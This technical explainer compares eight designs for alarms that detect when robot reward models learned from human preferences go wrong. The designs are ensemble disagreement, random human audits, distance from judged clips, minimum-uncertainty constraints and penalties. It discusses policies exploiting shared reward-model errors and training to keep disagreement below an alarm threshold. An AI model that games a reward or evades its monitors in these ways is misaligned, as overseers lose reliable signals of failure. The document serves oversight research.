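The ensembles can also make the same mistakes, because they learn from the same answers and networks with the same design may extrapolate alike. Afrin and Shihab showed that disagreement doesn't reveal errors that all the models share. Comparing the two ensembles' averages might not reveal these errors either, because the ensembles could share most of them.

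Giving the ensembles different answers would make them less alike, but a budget of 1,000 answers would then leave only 500 for each. A different network design or an extra camera would also help. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier work on language models in which ensembles gave better protection when their members differed before learning from preferences. Training three more small networks takes little computation, so a second ensemble may be worth having even though it solves only part of the problem.

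### Audit a random sample of clips

People can check the reward models directly, without using disagreement. The engineer draws pairs of clips at random from the task policy's recent runs, asks people which clip in each pair is better, and counts how often the reward models predicted the answer. The bonus can't distort this alarm by raising disagreement. This is also the only one of the eight designs that compares the models' predictions with new human judgements, which can reveal errors that all the models share.

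If the models predict 80 of 100 answers correctly, the standard error of the agreement rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}}=0.04,$$

or 4 percentage points. The true rate is probably between about 72% and 88%. At three to five seconds per answer, the audit takes five to eight minutes. Halving the standard error requires 400 answers.

An audit of this size can detect only large changes. The difference between two audits of 100 pairs has a standard error of about 6 points, so a fall from 80% to 60% would be clear, but a fall from 80% to 75% could easily be chance.

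Checking how often the reward models predict people's answers can also miss a rare failure. Suppose 2% of the pairs include a cup pushed off the table, and the models get all of those pairs wrong. If they still predict 80% of the other answers, the overall rate falls only from 80% to 78.4%. A random sample of 100 pairs also has a 13% chance of including no such push. Asking people to flag anything they would not accept would help. If they flag none of 100 random clips, the share of unacceptable clips is probably below 3%.

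These figures assume that the judgements are independent, but clips from the same run often resemble each other. Afrin and Shihab's formula for the effective number of models can also correct for this. If the 100 pairs consist of ten from each of ten runs, and results within a run have a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to only $100/(1+9\times0.2)\approx36$ independent pairs. The standard error rises from 4 to almost 7 points.

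People make mistakes too, so even a perfect reward model would not match their answers 100% of the time. Afrin and Shihab's idea of using two outside judges suggests a way to correct for this. If two people each give the wrong answer 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of pairs. The engineer can estimate their error rate from that figure. A reward model that matches one of them 80% of the time is then right about 87.5% of the time. The correction fails if both people make the same mistake, for example because neither can see the floor.

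The audit's answers can still train the reward models, but only after the engineer has compared them with the predictions. The audit also has to continue after the normal query budget runs out. REC similarly tests each reward model on the newest answers, but uses the result only to decide which model to reset. About a third of REC's query pairs are random, and using those for the audit would give roughly 33 pairs per round and a standard error of about 7 points.

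### Measure distance from judged behaviour

Since disagreement is only an indirect sign that nobody has judged similar behaviour, an alarm could measure this more directly. A simple version finds the distance from the robot's current state and action to the nearest pair in the judged clips:

$$d(s,a)=\min_i\bigl\lVert(s,a)-(s_i,a_i)\bigr\rVert.$$

Keller and colleagues' coverage score uses a more elaborate distance, though from training demonstrations instead of judged clips.

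Ensemble disagreement and distance from the training data can give different results. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested several uncertainty measures from ensembles of dynamics models. The measures identified prediction errors well but were less accurate at identifying states and actions far from the training data. The models could generalise, so their errors did not always grow with distance.

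Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report a stranger result with language models. They trained three versions of a model to stay close to a reference model to different degrees, then trained each one further against three reward models. The most tightly restricted version gave answers closest to the reward models' training data, yet the reward models disagreed most about those answers. This is weak evidence, because three versions would fall into any given order by chance one time in six. The paper is also inconsistent, since other passages describe the same answers as far from the training data.

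A warning based on distance from judged behaviour, instead of disagreement, will still give false alarms, because the disagreement bonus sends the robot into unjudged regions even in healthy runs. But distance doesn't depend on the models' scores. If nobody has judged a cup falling off the table but all three models give it about 0.70, disagreement is low and distance is high. If people have judged the fall and got it wrong, both are low.

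It is hard to choose a distance measure that matches what people care about. In the robot's raw coordinates, a cup 1 centimetre inside the table's edge is very close to one 1 centimetre beyond it, but only the second will fall. A learned representation might separate them better, or it might leave out the edge. Keller and colleagues found that unfamiliar conditions didn't always cause failures, so a distance alarm would also be better for requesting a check than for stopping the robot.

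### Require a minimum of uncertainty

With a bonus, more disagreement always earns more reward. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, encourage exploration by setting a minimum amount of uncertainty instead. Their algorithm, SBSRL, solves

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_s(\pi)\ge d_\sigma,\qquad J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta\ \text{ for every } m.$$

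Here $J_r$ is the expected reward from a run, and $J_s$ is the total uncertainty about the dynamics along that run, which must reach $d_\sigma$. SBSRL also samples many models $f^m$ of how the robot might move. For safety, the last condition keeps the expected cost $J_c$ below the limit $d$, with a margin $\Delta$, under every sampled model.

The same idea could apply to reward disagreement. Suppose a robot has three possible plans for a run of 100 steps.

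| Plan | Total average score | Total disagreement | Value with a bonus of 0.8 × disagreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lift the cup | 60 | 3 | 62.4 |
| Lift it with a new grip | 58 | 6 | 62.8 |
| Push it around the table | 50 | 30 | 74.0 |

With the bonus, the robot pushes the cup around. If it only has to reach a total disagreement of 5, it uses the new grip, the highest-scoring plan that meets this requirement. An alarm set at 0.16 per step, or 16 for the run, would go off for the pushing but not for the new grip. Exploration would no longer explain a total of 30, so the alarm would be better evidence of a problem.

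SBSRL adds exploration only when the best plan for the task isn't informative enough. In a pendulum task, it learned faster than a method that began with three or five episodes of pure exploration. Vignola and colleagues also used it on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind some tyres. It started from a model trained on earlier driving data. Over three training runs, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the safety limit. A version that applied the limit only to the ensemble's average estimate had higher collision costs.

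These experiments concern uncertainty about dynamics, which falls as the robot explores. Eventually no safe policy can reach the required minimum, so SBSRL stops exploring. With reward disagreement, the robot could keep meeting the minimum forever by returning to the same unjudged state after the last query, so the engineer would have to remove the requirement once queries end.

An upper limit on disagreement, meant to prevent false alarms, would train the robot to stay below the alarm threshold in failing runs as well as healthy ones. This is also the main problem with a penalty.

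### Penalise disagreement

A penalty reverses the sign of the bonus, so the policy trains on

$$\bar r(s,a)-\lambda\,\sigma(s,a),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The robot now has a reason to avoid disagreement, so healthy runs should set off fewer alarms.

Penalties for uncertainty are common in offline robot learning, where a policy trains on a fixed set of recorded data. A robot that explores can discover and correct a mistaken prediction, but an offline learner can't, so it may rely on a good outcome that its model wrongly predicts. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) reduced this risk by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty about dynamics from the reward. They proved that a policy's penalised return in the model is never higher than its true return, provided the uncertainty estimate is always at least as large as the model's error.

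In the original version of MOPO, each dynamics model predicted the next state and how much that prediction might vary, and the penalty was the largest of these predicted variations. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate lacks the guarantee their proof requires. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty in methods like MOPO as ensemble disagreement, a slightly different measure based on the spread among the models' predictions.

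In one test, MOPO had to teach a simulated cheetah to jump while running, using recordings of it running. It scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 for a similar method without the penalty and 1,809 for the best recorded run. The penalty thus allowed the policy to go well beyond the data. MOPO did worse on data from a single half-trained policy, where methods that stayed close to the recorded behaviour often beat it. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) used the spread among an ensemble's predictions to keep policies for real robots from relying on uncertain predictions.

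Singha's method divides by uncertainty instead of subtracting it. It gives each action the score

$$\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average estimate of future reward, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among value networks and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among simulated human raters. With $\lambda=2$ and $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, an action worth 6 with both uncertainties equal to 1 scores 2. The formula works as a penalty only when $\mu$ is positive. An action worth −6 would rise to −2, so uncertainty would make a bad action look better.

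In a gridworld with three traps that gave a misleading reward, the method reduced trap visits over the last 100 episodes from about 4,290 to 274. The average reward also fell, from 166 to 1.2. Much of that drop was intended, because most of the 166 came from the traps. But walking straight to the goal would have earned about 8, so the agent probably often failed to reach it.

In a smaller test with one trap, an ordinary learner visited the trap about 16 times per episode. Discounting for disagreement among the value networks reduced this to 4, and also discounting for disagreement among the raters reduced it to almost zero. Singha suggests that the networks sometimes agreed on a misleading reward and that the raters then provided a second signal. However, one simulated rater gave much noisier scores at traps than elsewhere, so the raters were bound to disagree there, whereas real people might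 all approve of the same bad behaviour.

A penalty gives no protection when the models make the same error. In Hahami and colleagues' analysis, the optimistic and pessimistic formulas give different values because the possible rewards for an action vary. If all three models give an action 0.70, both formulas return 0.70. So does taking the lowest score in the ensemble, which is the most pessimistic case of their formula.

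Penalizing disagreement changes which failures remain for the alarm to detect. Suppose that without a penalty, 50 of 1,000 runs fail, 40 from split errors and 10 from shared errors. If the alarm detects 90% of split-error failures and 2% of shared-error failures, it catches about 36 and misses about 14. Now suppose a penalty reduces split-error failures to 4, while shared-error failures rise to 12 because the robot spends more time where the models agree. Only 16 runs fail, but the alarm catches about 4 of them and misses about 12.

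The penalty has prevented two thirds of the failures, so it may well be worth using. But the detection rate has fallen from 72% to 24%, and the number of undetected failures has hardly changed. Low disagreement is also less reassuring, because the policy was trained to produce it. Auditing random clips is therefore especially useful alongside a penalty.

A penalty also discourages the robot from producing clips of behaviour that people haven't judged, so they have less chance to correct the reward models on that behaviour. While people are still being asked to judge clips, a separate exploration policy could supply the missing ones, with the penalty applied only to the task policy.

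### The eight designs compared

| Design | What it changes | Main cost or remaining problem | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the bonus first | Monitored runs earn no bonus | No alarm during exploration | *Offline Retraining for Online RL* trains a separate task policy without the bonus |
| Separate exploration policy | The monitored policy never earns the bonus | Extra task runs; exploration has no alarm | McCarthy and colleagues found better learning |
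| Calibrate without the bonus | The threshold fits a policy trained without the bonus | People must check many runs and repeat the process | No test with a bonus |
| Second ensemble | The bonus can't exploit chance errors in the alarm's models | Both ensembles may share labels and mistakes | No direct test |
| Random audit | The alarm uses human answers | Small samples miss rare failures | REC tests its models on new answers, but only to choose resets |
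| Distance from judged behaviour | The alarm doesn't depend on the models' scores | The bonus still raises distance; mistaken judgements stay hidden | Keller and colleagues tested distance from demonstrations |
| Minimum uncertainty | Disagreement above the minimum earns nothing | The requirement has to end with the queries | Vignola and colleagues tested it for dynamics |
| Penalty | The policy avoids disagreement | Remaining failures are more often shared errors | Singha found fewer trap visits |
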